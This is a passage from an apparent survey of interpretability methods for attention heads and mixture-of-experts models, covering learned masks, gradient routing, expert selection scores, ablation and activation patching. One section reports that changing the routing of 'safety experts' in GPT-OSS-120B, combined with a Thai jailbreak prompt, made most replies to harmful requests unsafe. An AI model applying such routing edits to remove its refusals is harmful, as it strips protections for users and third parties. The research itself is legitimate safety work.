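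| Irrelevant | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |

A facilitating head stays on even under pressure to remove it, an interfering head stays off even under pressure to keep it, and an irrelevant head is on or off depending on the pressure. Duplicated heads can still get misleading labels. In the three-head example, pressure to keep heads would leave both A and B on, while pressure to remove them could turn one off. The method would then label the head that stayed on as facilitating and the other as irrelevant.

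Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used sets of mathematics, syntax and commonsense problems, with ten random seeds for each combination of model and problem set. A head received a label if its score for that label was at least 0.5. For syntax, 63.0% of heads were irrelevant and 25.6% were facilitating, and the figures for commonsense questions were similar. For mathematics, 52.6% were facilitating and 39.0% were irrelevant, perhaps because the solutions involve many steps and several skills.

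To check the labels, they started with the model gated by $G^+$ and switched heads on and off in order of their scores. Turning off facilitating heads made the target text less likely, turning off irrelevant ones changed little, and turning off interfering ones made it more likely. The scores therefore predict the effects of interventions. However, each head was tested with the other gates from the same fit in place, so it might have a different role in the unmodified model or in another fit.

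The roles varied a great deal between fits. The next table gives the share of heads that counted as facilitating, as a range across the four models.

| Task | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Interchangeable heads would explain why a head is facilitating in one run and irrelevant in the next, but some heads switched between facilitating and interfering. On syntax in the smallest model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating in at least one run and 57.2% were interfering in at least one, so at least 29% received both labels. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. For example, a head that corrects another head's mistake would help while the other head is on and do harm once it is off. Unstable training of the gates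 could produce the same pattern, and repeated runs alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a single fit is a weak basis for labelling heads, especially on syntax, and Nam and colleagues say several fits may be necessary.

They also compared the gates with activation patching, which copies a head's output from one prompt into the model's run on another. Heads that patching had identified for two kinds of task scored much higher on facilitation than other heads. The comparison used each head's highest facilitation score from 10 or 20 fits. Using the highest score allows for duplicated heads, but it is a lenient standard when most heads look facilitating in at least one fit.

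The method adds one parameter per head, takes minutes to fit and does not need contrasting prompts. Nam and colleagues also say it needs no labelled data, because it uses ordinary next-token prediction. But the target texts have to exhibit the behaviour, which for context faithfulness means labelled answers to altered documents. The scores would also reflect everything else the task involves, such as reading the question.

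A contrastive version of the method fits one mask to preserve one form of a task while breaking another. Nam and colleagues used six simple word tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or translating it into French. One form of each task gave ten worked examples in the prompt, and the other gave a written instruction and one example. They fitted the mask on five tasks and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy collapsed on the form the mask was meant to break but often survived on the other. On turning singular nouns into plurals, a mask that preserved learning from examples reduced accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with an instruction. The reverse mask was less selective, because it also reduced accuracy with an instruction, which it was meant to preserve, from 98% to 21%.

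Nam and colleagues infer that following instructions and learning from examples may rely on separable heads. The CodeLlama circuits of Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the two abilities share many components. They fitted one circuit to instructions and another to examples, and 62.7% of the connections in the smaller circuit also appeared in the larger. The circuit for examples still scored 75.75% when the prompt gave an instruction. The two studies used different models, tasks and objectives. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning, which identifies parts that suffice for one form of prompt, whether or not the other form also uses them. Nam and colleagues used a contrastive loss, which is lower for any gating that damages performance on one form and spares the other, so even small differences between the forms can shape the gates. Their success shows that gating heads can separate the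 two abilities, but the unmodified model may still use many of the same heads for both.

### LoFiT

*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) uses a trained selector to decide where to modify a model. It first learns a set of scaling factors for every head from at most 500 labelled examples, with a penalty that keeps most factors near the value that leaves the head's output unchanged. It selects the 3–10% of heads whose factors moved furthest from that value. It then discards the factors and trains an offset vector for each selected head, which the model adds to that head's output from then on.

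A large scaling factor marks a head where a change would help, but the head may not have contributed to the behaviour before, and the change may be a reduction. Selecting heads this way worked somewhat better than choosing them at random. Across three models and three tasks, average accuracy was 73.4% with the selected heads and 69.4% with the same number of random heads. The untuned models averaged about 38%, so training offsets on random heads achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement.

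In one task, which is close to context faithfulness, the model has to imagine that a fact is different and then answer a question that depends on the change. The selected heads beat random ones on this task by 1.5 percentage points in Llama 2-7B and by 9.1 in Llama 2-13B. An improvement after tuning a head is therefore weak evidence that the head was responsible for the behaviour, unless the researcher also compares it with other heads.

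### Putting a behaviour in a chosen place

With gradient routing, the researcher chooses where in the model a particular thing will be learned before training, instead of looking for it afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by masking gradients according to the data. The model computes its predictions as usual, but when it learns from selected examples, the mask blocks updates to every part outside the chosen region.

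In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and chose the first number in its residual stream as the place for "California". Wherever "California" was the next word, they blocked the gradients to all the other numbers in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely aligned with the chosen number included not only "California" but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. They call this absorption, meaning that related material gathers in a region once training has established it. Adding a value to the chosen number made the model write about California.

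The result doesn't show where an ordinarily trained model stores its knowledge of California, because Cloud and colleagues chose the first number in advance and could have chosen another. Knowing the location is useful for removing knowledge. They note that models often relearn a concept quickly after researchers have pruned the parts that seemed to hold it, possibly because it is so hard to find exactly the right parts after training.

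Later methods take the same approach. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserved some heads and neurons in every layer of a 254-million-parameter model for biology, then set them to zero after training. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of further biology training, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies such masking to an MoE model, confining hazardous knowledge to experts that a developer can remove. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) confines updates from examples of cheating on a task to a set of added neurons, then deletes those neurons.

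Directional routing also shapes a model during training, although the researcher does not choose which parts of the model handle what. In *Directional Routing in Transformers*, Taylor (2026) trained a 433-million-parameter model in which each attention head has four learned directions. A router in each layer reads an average of the whole text and decides how much of each direction to remove from the head's output. Switching off all the routers reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero on eight factual prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France. It also reduced accuracy at continuing repeated patterns from 93.4% to 0%, whereas removing the three heads most associated with that skill left accuracy at 92.5%.

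Taylor concludes that the routers are indispensable and individual heads are not. This holds for a model whose other weights were trained alongside the routers, so its later layers had never received unfiltered head outputs. Taylor replies that training could have left the routers with little influence and did not. That is a fair point about this model, but it doesn't show how a model without such routers recalls facts. The evidence on factual recall is also thin, because it comes from one training run in which the model gave "Paris" a probability of only 0.12% even with the routers on. Setting every routing weight to one half instead of zero kept that probability at 0.08%, so much of the collapse on this prompt depended on how the routers were disabled. On predicting text more generally, even the best constant setting raised perplexity from 15.0 to 3,575.

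## The case for counting which experts the unmodified model uses

Every mixture-of-experts model already contains a trained selector, its router. The router learned to match tokens to experts throughout pretraining, on far more text than any researcher would use to retrain it. If it sends two kinds of prompt to different experts, those experts are tied in some way to the difference between the prompts. A researcher can find them without any training by running the prompts and recording which experts the router selects.

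The counts describe the model as it is, whereas a retrained router belongs to a slightly different model. The router already chooses experts for every token, so logging its choices adds almost no overhead, as Fayyaz and colleagues point out.

Comparing two sets of prompts also weakens the objection that load balancing distorts selection counts. If balancing has lowered an expert's selection rate by ten percentage points on all text, a plain count understates the expert's usefulness, but the difference between its rates on the two sets stays the same. But balancing may have lowered an expert's rate mainly on the prompts where it is most useful, which would shrink the difference. And an expert that the router selects on neither set has a difference of zero, however much it would help if selected.

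The approach also depends on routers sorting text consistently, and there is good evidence that some do. In *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, Zihan Wang, Deli Chen and colleagues (2024) took two samples of text from each of six tasks and recorded which experts DeepSeek-V2-Lite used most. In an average layer, the top six experts were nearly the same for two samples of one task and almost entirely different for samples of different tasks. But the tasks were very unlike each other. One was translating Cherokee into English and another was turning instructions for home appliances into the JSON data format, so the router may have been sorting by vocabulary or layout. Fayyaz and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about other models. OLMoE's developers found experts that specialise in areas such as code and scientific writing, while Mixtral's developers found no clear specialists by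 subject and thought that syntax mattered more.

### Risk difference

SteerMoE, the method of Fayyaz and colleagues, starts with pairs of prompts that contrast two behaviours. The model reads both sets, and the researcher counts the tokens on which each expert was among the *k* that ran. If expert $i$ ran on $A_i^{(1)}$ of the $N^{(1)}$ tokens in the first set and on $A_i^{(2)}$ of the $N^{(2)}$ tokens in the second, its risk difference is

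$$\Delta_i = \frac{A_i^{(1)}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A_i^{(2)}}{N^{(2)}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, with positive scores for experts associated with the first behaviour and negative scores for those associated with the second. SteerMoE can then steer the model by forcing the positive-scoring experts on or the negative-scoring experts off.

For context faithfulness, the prompt pairs come from SQuAD, where each question has a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. One prompt gives the passage and then the question, and the other gives only the question. Fayyaz and colleagues count selections only on the question's tokens, so the counted words are the same in both prompts and the passage's words can't raise an expert's count, as they can in Router Lens. They interpret a positive score as a sign that the expert helps the model use the passage, and a negative score as a sign that it helps the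 model answer from memory.

The table gives invented selection rates for three experts on the question tokens.

| Expert | With document | Without document | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 18% | 0.24 | 3.3 |
| B | 90% | 88% | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.005 | 50 |

A plain count on the document prompts ranks B first, although B runs almost as often without a document. The risk difference ranks A first. The odds ratio, a common statistic for comparing two rates, ranks C first. But across 10,000 question tokens, C's score is based on 50 selections in one set and one in the other, so a few chance selections could change it greatly.

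Fayyaz and colleagues chose the risk difference because it is less sensitive to such noise. They also compared it with the logarithm of the odds ratio, using each score to choose 500 experts to switch off in Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a test in which the prompt states something false and the model has to answer accordingly, accuracy rose from 81% to 97% with the risk difference and to 82% with the log-odds ratio. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the risk difference, because switching off an expert that rarely runs changes very little. A score that favours frequently used experts would have an advantage even if it were no better at finding the ones connected with documents.

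The preference for frequently selected experts is also a weakness. An expert's risk difference can't exceed the higher of its two selection rates. Suppose an expert runs only on the last token of a twelve-token question, and only when there is a document. Its score is 0.08, a third of A's, even though it runs just as the model is about to answer. Such experts may be common, given Engmann and colleagues' evidence that experts matter mostly on particular tokens.

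The score ranks experts but doesn't determine how many to switch on or off. Fayyaz and colleagues recommend trying different numbers and keeping the one that best combines task performance and fluency. Measuring task performance usually requires answers to check against, so this step may need labels even though the ranking doesn't. For faithfulness in Mixtral, they forced 10 of the 256 experts on and 100 off. Those 110 experts are 43% of the total, so the set does little to localise the behaviour. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they switched off 500 of 6,144 experts and forced none on. All 500 had run more often when the document was missing. Fayyaz and colleagues interpret such experts as being for answering from memory, so the result doesn't identify any for reading the document.

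### What else a document changes

Adding a passage makes the prompt longer and moves the question to a later position. Either change could affect routing, and Fayyaz and colleagues report no control for either. The passage also introduces the subject before the question does. If both mention Marie Curie, the question repeats her name only in the prompt with the passage, so an expert that responds to repeated words would get a positive score.

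A third set of prompts could separate these effects. It would put an unrelated passage of the same length before each question, under the same "Document" label. Suppose expert A runs on 42% of question tokens after the right passage, 39% after an unrelated one and 18% after none. Then 0.21 of its 0.24 score comes from having any passage at all, and only 0.03 comes from the passage being relevant. An expert with rates of 30%, 12% and 11% would have a lower risk difference, 0.19, but would be a much better candidate. To control for repeated words as well, the researcher could use a passage of the same length on the same subject that doesn't contain the answer.

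Even a well-controlled comparison of this kind might not isolate faithfulness, because SQuAD's passages are unaltered and often agree with the model's memory. Comparing them with passages altered to contradict that memory would isolate it better. Counting experts only on the question's tokens also misses those the model uses while writing its answer.

The safety experiment has a different confound. To find experts connected with refusing harmful requests, Fayyaz and colleagues paired each request with a refusal and with a harmful reply, then counted how often the model selected each expert on the reply's tokens. The two sets of replies therefore contain different words. The refusals came from a list of 12 stock sentences, several of which begin with an apology. In Qwen3, the word "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most strongly tied to safe replies. Fayyaz and colleagues regard this as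 evidence that the experts are interpretable, but we would also expect it if many of them handle apologies rather than refusals. Testing replies that apologise for something harmless, such as a late delivery, would help to distinguish these explanations.

One of their results is hard to explain by wording alone. They identified safety experts in GPT-OSS-120B from English text, then tested the model on harmful requests in Thai, using a prompt designed to get around its safeguards. All the replies were safe with the normal routing, but only 7.3% were safe with the altered routing. At least some of the experts they found must therefore affect refusals in Thai, even though the counts came only from English text.

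### Expert-specialised fine-tuning

An older use of selection counts was to decide which experts to train. Expert-specialised fine-tuning, the method Zihan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs sample text from a task through the model, scores the experts, and then updates only the top-scoring ones. It has two alternative scores. The token selection ratio is the formula that Router Lens later adopted, computed here with the original router. The other score is the average gate score:

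$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{t=1}^{L_j} g_i(x_{jt})$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples, $L_j$ is the length of sample $j$, and $g_i(x_{jt})$ is the weight that the router gives expert $i$ on token $t$ of that sample, or zero if the expert doesn't run. Unlike the selection ratio, this score accounts for how much weight an expert gets. But the weight is only a rough guide to an expert's contribution, because some experts produce larger output vectors than others.

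In each layer, the method selects the highest-scoring experts until their total score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and 64 equally used experts, it selects 13. If the top two experts score 0.12 and 0.09, it selects only those two. The number selected therefore depends on how concentrated the routing is, which improves on Router Lens's fixed number per layer. But every layer contributes some experts, even if its routing has nothing to do with the task.

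Zihan Wang and colleagues found that just 32 samples of 4,096 tokens, about 131,000 tokens in total, were enough to score the experts. The scores don't depend on whether the model answers correctly. Both scores worked about equally well. After training the chosen experts, average performance across eight tests was 50.2 with the gate score and 49.4 with the selection ratio, compared with 51.0 after training the whole model and 33.6 before any training.

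Like Router Lens's ratio, neither score subtracts a baseline, so both favour experts that run on everything. This may not matter much for choosing what to train, since such experts also run on the task, but it makes the scores less useful for attribution.

### Reasoning markers

Some behaviours leave a visible sign in the text. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, write one marker when they begin reasoning and another when they finish. Mengru Wang, Xingyu Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, look for experts that run on the opening marker more often than elsewhere. Their method, RICE, starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

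$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{expert runs} \mid \text{marker})}{P(\text{expert runs})}$$

Dividing the pointwise mutual information (PMI) by $-\log_2 P(\text{expert runs and token is marker})$ gives the normalised score, nPMI, which ranges from −1 (never together) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (only together).

Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens while answering 30 problems, with one opening marker per answer. An expert that runs on all 30 markers and on 1% of all tokens has a PMI of log₂ 100, or about 6.6. Dividing by log₂ 10,000, about 13.3, gives an nPMI of 0.5. An expert that runs on all 30 markers and on half of all tokens has an nPMI of 0.08. Unlike a plain count, nPMI is low for experts that run on most tokens.

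RICE then subtracts the expert's nPMI with the closing marker and with the word "Alternatively", which often appears when the model abandons one approach for another. This is meant to find experts specific to starting to reason. The experts with the highest resulting scores are the "cognitive experts", and RICE increases their weights as the model runs.

The method needs only text that the model has written itself. For mathematics, Mengru Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's answers to 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. For physics, chemistry and biology, they used its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The scores don't depend on the correct answers, but the researchers chose how many experts to strengthen, and by how much, based on the model's accuracy on the mathematics problems.

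The opening marker makes the method easy to apply but limits what it can find. An expert would get the highest possible nPMI with the marker by running on it and on no other token, so it would take no part in the thousands of tokens of reasoning that follow. An expert that did much of the reasoning would run often and score low. The marker is also always the same token at the start of the reasoning, so a high score may reflect the token or its position rather than any role in the reasoning.

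Mengru Wang and colleagues found that the same two experts ranked highest for mathematics and physics, and they suggest that the two subjects share a way of reasoning. A shared marker could also explain that overlap. It doesn't so easily explain why the top two experts for chemistry and biology were different, though the subtracted terms may vary between subjects. Wang and colleagues call the cognitive expert a hypothetical construct and offer no theoretical reason to think it exists.

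RICE can't be used directly for context faithfulness, because models don't write a marker when they rely on a document. Fayyaz and colleagues likewise criticise the method for working only where an explicit thinking token exists.

### Domain experts and driver experts

Two papers from 2026 use routing to test whether experts specialise in subjects or kinds of task, which they call domains. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, examined Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on three domains, which were recognising emotions in television dialogue, general knowledge and school mathematics. Their score for expert $i$ in domain $D$ is

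$$S_i(D) = \big(1 - H_i(D)\big)\,A_i(D)$$

Here $A_i$ is the expert's selection rate and $H_i$ is the average of $-p \log p$, where $p$ is its share of the weight among the experts that run. The first factor is meant to reward experts that the router selects with certainty, but it also rewards experts that get almost no weight, because $-p \log p$ is small when $p$ is close to either 0 or 1. With natural logarithms, the first factor is 0.95 for an expert that always gets 95% of the weight, 0.92 for one that always gets 2%, and 0.63 for one that always gets 37%. An expert with almost no influence can therefore score well above one that supplies over a third of the layer's output.

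The score needs only text sorted by domain, with no answers. However, the formula scores each domain separately and doesn't subtract one score from another, so an expert that runs on everything can score well in all three. Hu, Li and colleagues also interpret the scores inconsistently. They define a high score as the sign of a domain expert, but later treat unusually low scores in Mixtral as evidence of strong specialisation. Their broader finding, that general-purpose experts account for most selections and only a minority show a clear preference, is more plausible than any particular list of domain experts.

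They identify their second category, driver experts, by intervention rather than counting. They change the router's scores by a fixed amount, run the model again, and measure how far its predictions move. An expert is a driver if the movement is large. This test needs no answers or training, and it can pick out experts whose routing affects the output even if they run no more often in one domain than in another. It can't show whether an expert helps, because it measures how much the predictions change, not whether they improve.

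On mathematics, the drivers did matter more than the domain experts. Reducing the domain experts' router scores lowered DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy from 84.6% to 81.3%, while reducing the drivers' scores lowered it to 75.8%. On general knowledge, reducing the domain experts' scores lowered the same model's accuracy more, so neither test was consistently better at finding experts that the model needs.

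Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, answer yes after testing ten models with between 3.8 and 120 billion parameters. They first look for the tokens in a domain's questions that most affect the model's prediction loss. To estimate a token's effect, they multiply its embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, by the gradient of the loss. They label the top 15–50% of tokens domain-specific and the rest common. An expert's score is then

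$$g_i = P(\text{expert runs}) \times \big[P(\text{specific} \mid \text{expert runs}) - P(\text{common} \mid \text{expert runs})\big]$$

The test needs the text of the questions but not the answers. It also needs gradients, which take more computation than running the model forwards and recording which experts it uses.

The bracket is meant to pick out experts that process domain-specific tokens disproportionately often, but it is positive only if such tokens make up more than half of what the expert processes. Suppose 30% of all tokens are domain-specific. An expert that runs on 40% of tokens, of which 45% are domain-specific, scores 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.55), or −0.04. An expert that runs on 1% of tokens, of which only the average 30% are domain-specific, scores 0.01 × (0.3 − 0.7), or −0.004, and so ranks higher. This is harmless if enough experts have positive scores to fill the list, and subtracting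 the overall share of domain-specific tokens, rather than the expert's share of other tokens, would remove the problem. The score also uses text from only one domain, so an expert that processes influential words in any kind of text would look like a mathematics expert when the researcher supplies mathematics questions.

To check that the experts were specialised, Do and colleagues tripled the router's weight for the top-scoring mathematics expert in each model. All ten models improved on mathematics questions, but the main experiment didn't include a randomly chosen expert for comparison. This matters because accuracy can also rise when a subject's experts are given less weight. In another experiment, they varied the weight of 20 biology experts in GPT-OSS-20B, whose normal accuracy on biology was 76.4%. Accuracy rose to 77.0% both when they multiplied the weight by ten and when they divided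 it by ten.

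## The case for measuring effects in the unmodified model

Do and colleagues found their subject experts by analysing which tokens the router sent to them, but to show that those experts mattered, they had to change the experts' weights and see whether accuracy changed. Other researchers start by intervening on components. They treat responsibility as causal, so changing a component responsible for a behaviour should change that behaviour. To test whether a component is responsible, they keep the model's weights frozen, alter the component's output as the model runs, and compare the results.

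An intervention lasts for one run and leaves the model unchanged, unlike retraining the router. Choosing the intervention is difficult, though. In the toy layer with experts A to D, removing A led to a drop of half a point or no drop, depending on what happened to A's weight.

### Ablation

An ablation replaces a component's output with a constant. In zero ablation, the constant is zero, so the component adds nothing to the residual stream. In mean ablation, the constant is the component's average output over some reference text.

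Suppose a head always adds 5 to the stream in some direction, plus 1 if the document contains the answer and minus 1 if it doesn't. Zero ablation removes this useful signal but also shifts the stream by 5. Later layers never encountered that shift in training, so the shift alone might make accuracy collapse. Mean ablation keeps the 5 and removes only the part that varies, but the result depends on the reference text used to compute the mean. If every reference prompt has a document containing the answer, the mean is 6, and ablation leaves the signal in place.

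The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter little for some heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, tried both on five attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

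Experts raise a further choice because a layer's output is a weighted sum. Let $y$ be that output, and suppose the weights of the experts that run add up to 1. Removing expert $e$ and leaving its weight $g_e$ unassigned changes the output by $-g_e E_e$. Sharing its weight among the other running experts, in proportion to their own weights, changes the output by

$$\frac{g_e}{1-g_e}\,(y - E_e)$$

Leaving an expert's weight unassigned measures everything the expert contributes, so the change is large whenever its weighted output is large. Redistributing the weight measures only what is distinctive about the expert. That change is large only if the expert's output differs from the layer's combined output, so an expert that duplicates the others shows no effect. Neither edit lets the router bring in the next expert on its list, as it would if a developer deleted the expert from the model.

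### Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, instead of with a constant. Take two one-line documents, "Google developed the iPod" and "Someone developed the iPod", each followed by the question of who developed it. The researcher runs the model on both, calling the first run clean and the second corrupted, and saves every component's output. The measure, $M$, could be the model's score for Google minus its score for Apple. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with one component's clean output inserted and lets the later layers recompute. The component's effect is

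$$M(\text{corrupted run with the clean output inserted}) - M(\text{corrupted run})$$

The two prompts share their length, their layout and the question, so a component that responds only to those has no effect.

When components duplicate each other, the result of patching depends on its direction. In the learned-mask example, either head A or head B can supply the document's answer. Inserting A's clean output into the corrupted run restores the answer, so A appears fully responsible. But inserting A's corrupted output into the clean run changes nothing, because B still supplies the answer, so A appears irrelevant. Patching into the corrupted run finds components that are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching into the clean run finds components that are necessary for it.

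Each patch needs its own run. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, so testing every expert on 100 pairs of prompts takes 614,400 runs. A gradient approximation, often called attribution patching, makes this much cheaper. If $a$ is a component's output, then

$$M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

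Two forward passes give the outputs, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components at once, so each pair needs three passes instead of thousands.

The formula extends a straight line from one point, so it is inaccurate where the true relationship curves. Suppose the measure is the probability of the document's answer, and one head moves it along the S-shaped curve $\sigma(a)$, from 0.5 when the head contributes 0 to 0.998 when it contributes 6. The slope at 0 is 0.25, which predicts a rise of 1.5, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The slope at 6, the head's contribution in the clean run, is only 0.0025, which predicts that removing the head would lower the probability by 0.015. The true change is 0.498 in both directions. Measuring score differences instead of probabilities avoids this curve, but attention heads contain similar ones. Averaging the gradient at several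 points between the two values reduces the error but requires more passes.

A linear estimate also implies that the effects of several patches add up. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, tested this in GPT2-small by intervening on pairs of heads and pairs of feed-forward layers. They subtracted the two separate effects from the joint effect and found that the remainder was positive for some pairs and negative for others. Earlier studies had found nearly additive effects, so whether the approximation is safe depends on the model and the measure.

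Some methods change nothing in the model. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes one, UNPACK, which uses neither patches nor gradients. It starts from the predicted word and passes credit backwards through a single saved run, dividing each component's credit among the earlier components that fed it. In GPT-2 small, on the test with two names, UNPACK gave the most credit to the correct name on 97% of prompts and recovered three known connections between heads. But several rules for dividing the credit are defensible, and the paper compares six. The credit has a causal meaning only to the extent that separate knockout experiments agree with it.

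### Counterfactual Expert Impact

Hu and colleagues apply ablation to every expert in a mixture-of-experts model. Their method first runs the unmodified model on 1,000 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages, and records the loss on each token. The 10% with the highest loss, about 100 tokens, are the hard tokens. For each expert, the method takes the hard tokens on which the router selected that expert, a set $T_e$. It then removes the expert, redistributes its weight, and computes the loss again. Counterfactual Expert Impact (CEI) is the average rise:

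$$\text{CEI}_e = \frac{1}{|T_e|}\sum_{t \in T_e}\big(\ell_{\text{without } e}(t) - \ell(t)\big)$$

If an expert runs on four hard tokens, and removing it changes the loss by 0.9, 0.1, −0.2 and 0, its CEI is the average, 0.2. A positive score means the other running experts couldn't make up for the loss of this one. A negative score means the model did better on those tokens without it. Because the average covers only the tokens the expert ran on, an expert doesn't score higher just for running often, as it would in a selection count.

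CEI gives no score to an expert that the router never selected on a hard token, because there is nothing to average. This is a problem for a method meant to find dormant experts, and the small sample makes it worse. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, so 100 hard tokens produce 800 selections in each layer, an average of about six per expert. If an expert runs on 1% of tokens, and its selections are independent, there is a 37% chance that it runs on none of the 100. CEI can show that an expert is more useful than its router scores suggest only if the router selected that expert at least once in the sample.

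Small samples also complicate the main evidence for dormancy. Hu and colleagues plotted each expert's CEI in layer 22 of Qwen3-30B-A3B against the router's confidence in that expert. Many experts had a high CEI but very low router confidence, and layers 29 and 36 showed the same pattern. But an average over two tokens varies more than an average over twenty, so rarely selected experts would have the most extreme scores even if all experts were equally useful. The plot also marks experts with a harmful impact, which chance would produce too. And an expert that the router correctly reserves for a few rare tokens would also have low overall confidence and a high impact when it runs. Recomputing the scores on a second sample of text would show how much of the pattern is stable.

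Hu and colleagues interpret hard tokens as those that require rare knowledge. Some do, such as the surname of an obscure politician. Others are hard because nothing in the text determines them, like the next word after "She opened the box and found a". An expert can lower the loss on such a word by spreading probability over many plausible continuations, which doesn't require storing any facts.

The paper scores layers as well as experts. It multiplies a layer's output by 1.1, measures the average rise in loss on the hard tokens, and divides it by the rise on the easy tokens, the 10% with the lowest loss. Without this division, early layers would look important for every kind of token, because a disturbance in an early layer grows as it passes through the later ones. If disturbing one layer raises the loss by 0.05 on hard tokens and 0.01 on easy ones, its ratio is 5. A later layer with rises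 of 0.02 and 0.001 has a ratio of 20, so it counts as more knowledge-intensive.

Hu and colleagues derive this correction by assuming that the growth is the same for hard and easy tokens and that easy tokens depend on every layer to the same small degree. The second assumption is doubtful because some layers may specialise in the grammar and common phrases that make tokens easy. The ratio can also be unstable because the rise on easy tokens is likely to be tiny. A change in that rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 would halve a layer's score.

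### Tracing facts to an expert in Qwen3-30B

CEI averages over whatever web text contains. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) uses activation patching on a much narrower behaviour, recalling a fact. The prompts come from CounterFact, used here without documents. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the measure is the model's score for the true answer, "Virginia", minus its score for a false one, "Milan".

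Lu and colleagues corrupt a run by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, here the name of the road. They keep only facts for which the clean margin is at least 1 and the noise lowers it by at least 0.5. They collect 256 such facts for each of two models, then use half to choose a layer and an expert and the other half to test the choice.

They first patched whole MoE layers, restoring each layer's clean output at the last token of the prompt. Then, within the best layer, they restored one expert at a time. If $c_e$ is the expert's weighted output, the patch adds

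$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noised})$$

to the layer's output in the noised run. The routing stays fixed and the other experts' weights don't change, so the patch measures an expert's whole contribution, unlike CEI. An expert was eligible only if it ran on at least 64 of the 128 facts in the first half. Among the eligible experts, Lu and colleagues chose the one whose patch restored the most on average. The table gives the results on the second half, in the units of the score difference.

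| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Margin restored by the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Margin restored by the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Expert's advantage over other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 alone accounts for 51.4% of the layer's average effect. It was the most effective of the layer's active experts on 53 of the 115 facts for which Lu and colleagues could rank it. They selected the same expert each time they changed how they split the facts or how often an expert had to run. The patch also carries information about the particular fact. When they inserted expert 69's patch from a different fact, the margin fell by 0.032 instead of rising.

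Some of this advantage comes from the size of the expert's output. Lu and colleagues compared expert 69 with the active expert whose router weight was closest to its own and found an advantage of 0.459. Scaling the two patches to the same length reduced the advantage to 0.188, so size accounts for more than half of it. The remaining advantage suggests that the direction of the output matters too.

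"Factual recall" may also be too broad a name for what the expert does. Patching it raised the margin by an average of 1.24 for facts about which region a place is in and 1.07 for facts about which country something is in, but only 0.02 for genres and 0.04 for the positions athletes play. Each average covers only six or seven facts, but they are consistent with the expert mainly helping with places. The rule that an expert had to run on half of the facts would exclude any expert that specialises in a rarer kind of fact.

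The patch made the true answer more probable on 67.2% of the facts, but never made it the model's top prediction. Restoring the whole layer added another 0.458, so other experts in the layer also contribute.

In Mixtral, by contrast, restoring the chosen expert did less than restoring the other active expert. Restoring both reproduced the layer's effect and beat random pairs from the same layer by 0.303. That comparison is lenient because many random pairs include an expert that ran in neither the clean nor the noised run, so patching it changes nothing. When Lu and colleagues used only pairs in which each expert had run in at least one of the two runs, the advantage was 0.176. A layer can therefore matter for a behaviour even when no single expert in it does. Lu and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's eight large experts may divide the work less finely than Qwen3's 128 small ones, but the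 models also differ in their training data and in which facts passed the filter.

### Finding a few heads among many

Attention heads have no router to narrow the search, so every head is a candidate on every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one by zero ablation takes 1,024 evaluations of the model. Finding five heads by repeating the search after each choice takes 5,120. Bair and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations by switching off many heads at a time and then working out which ones were responsible.

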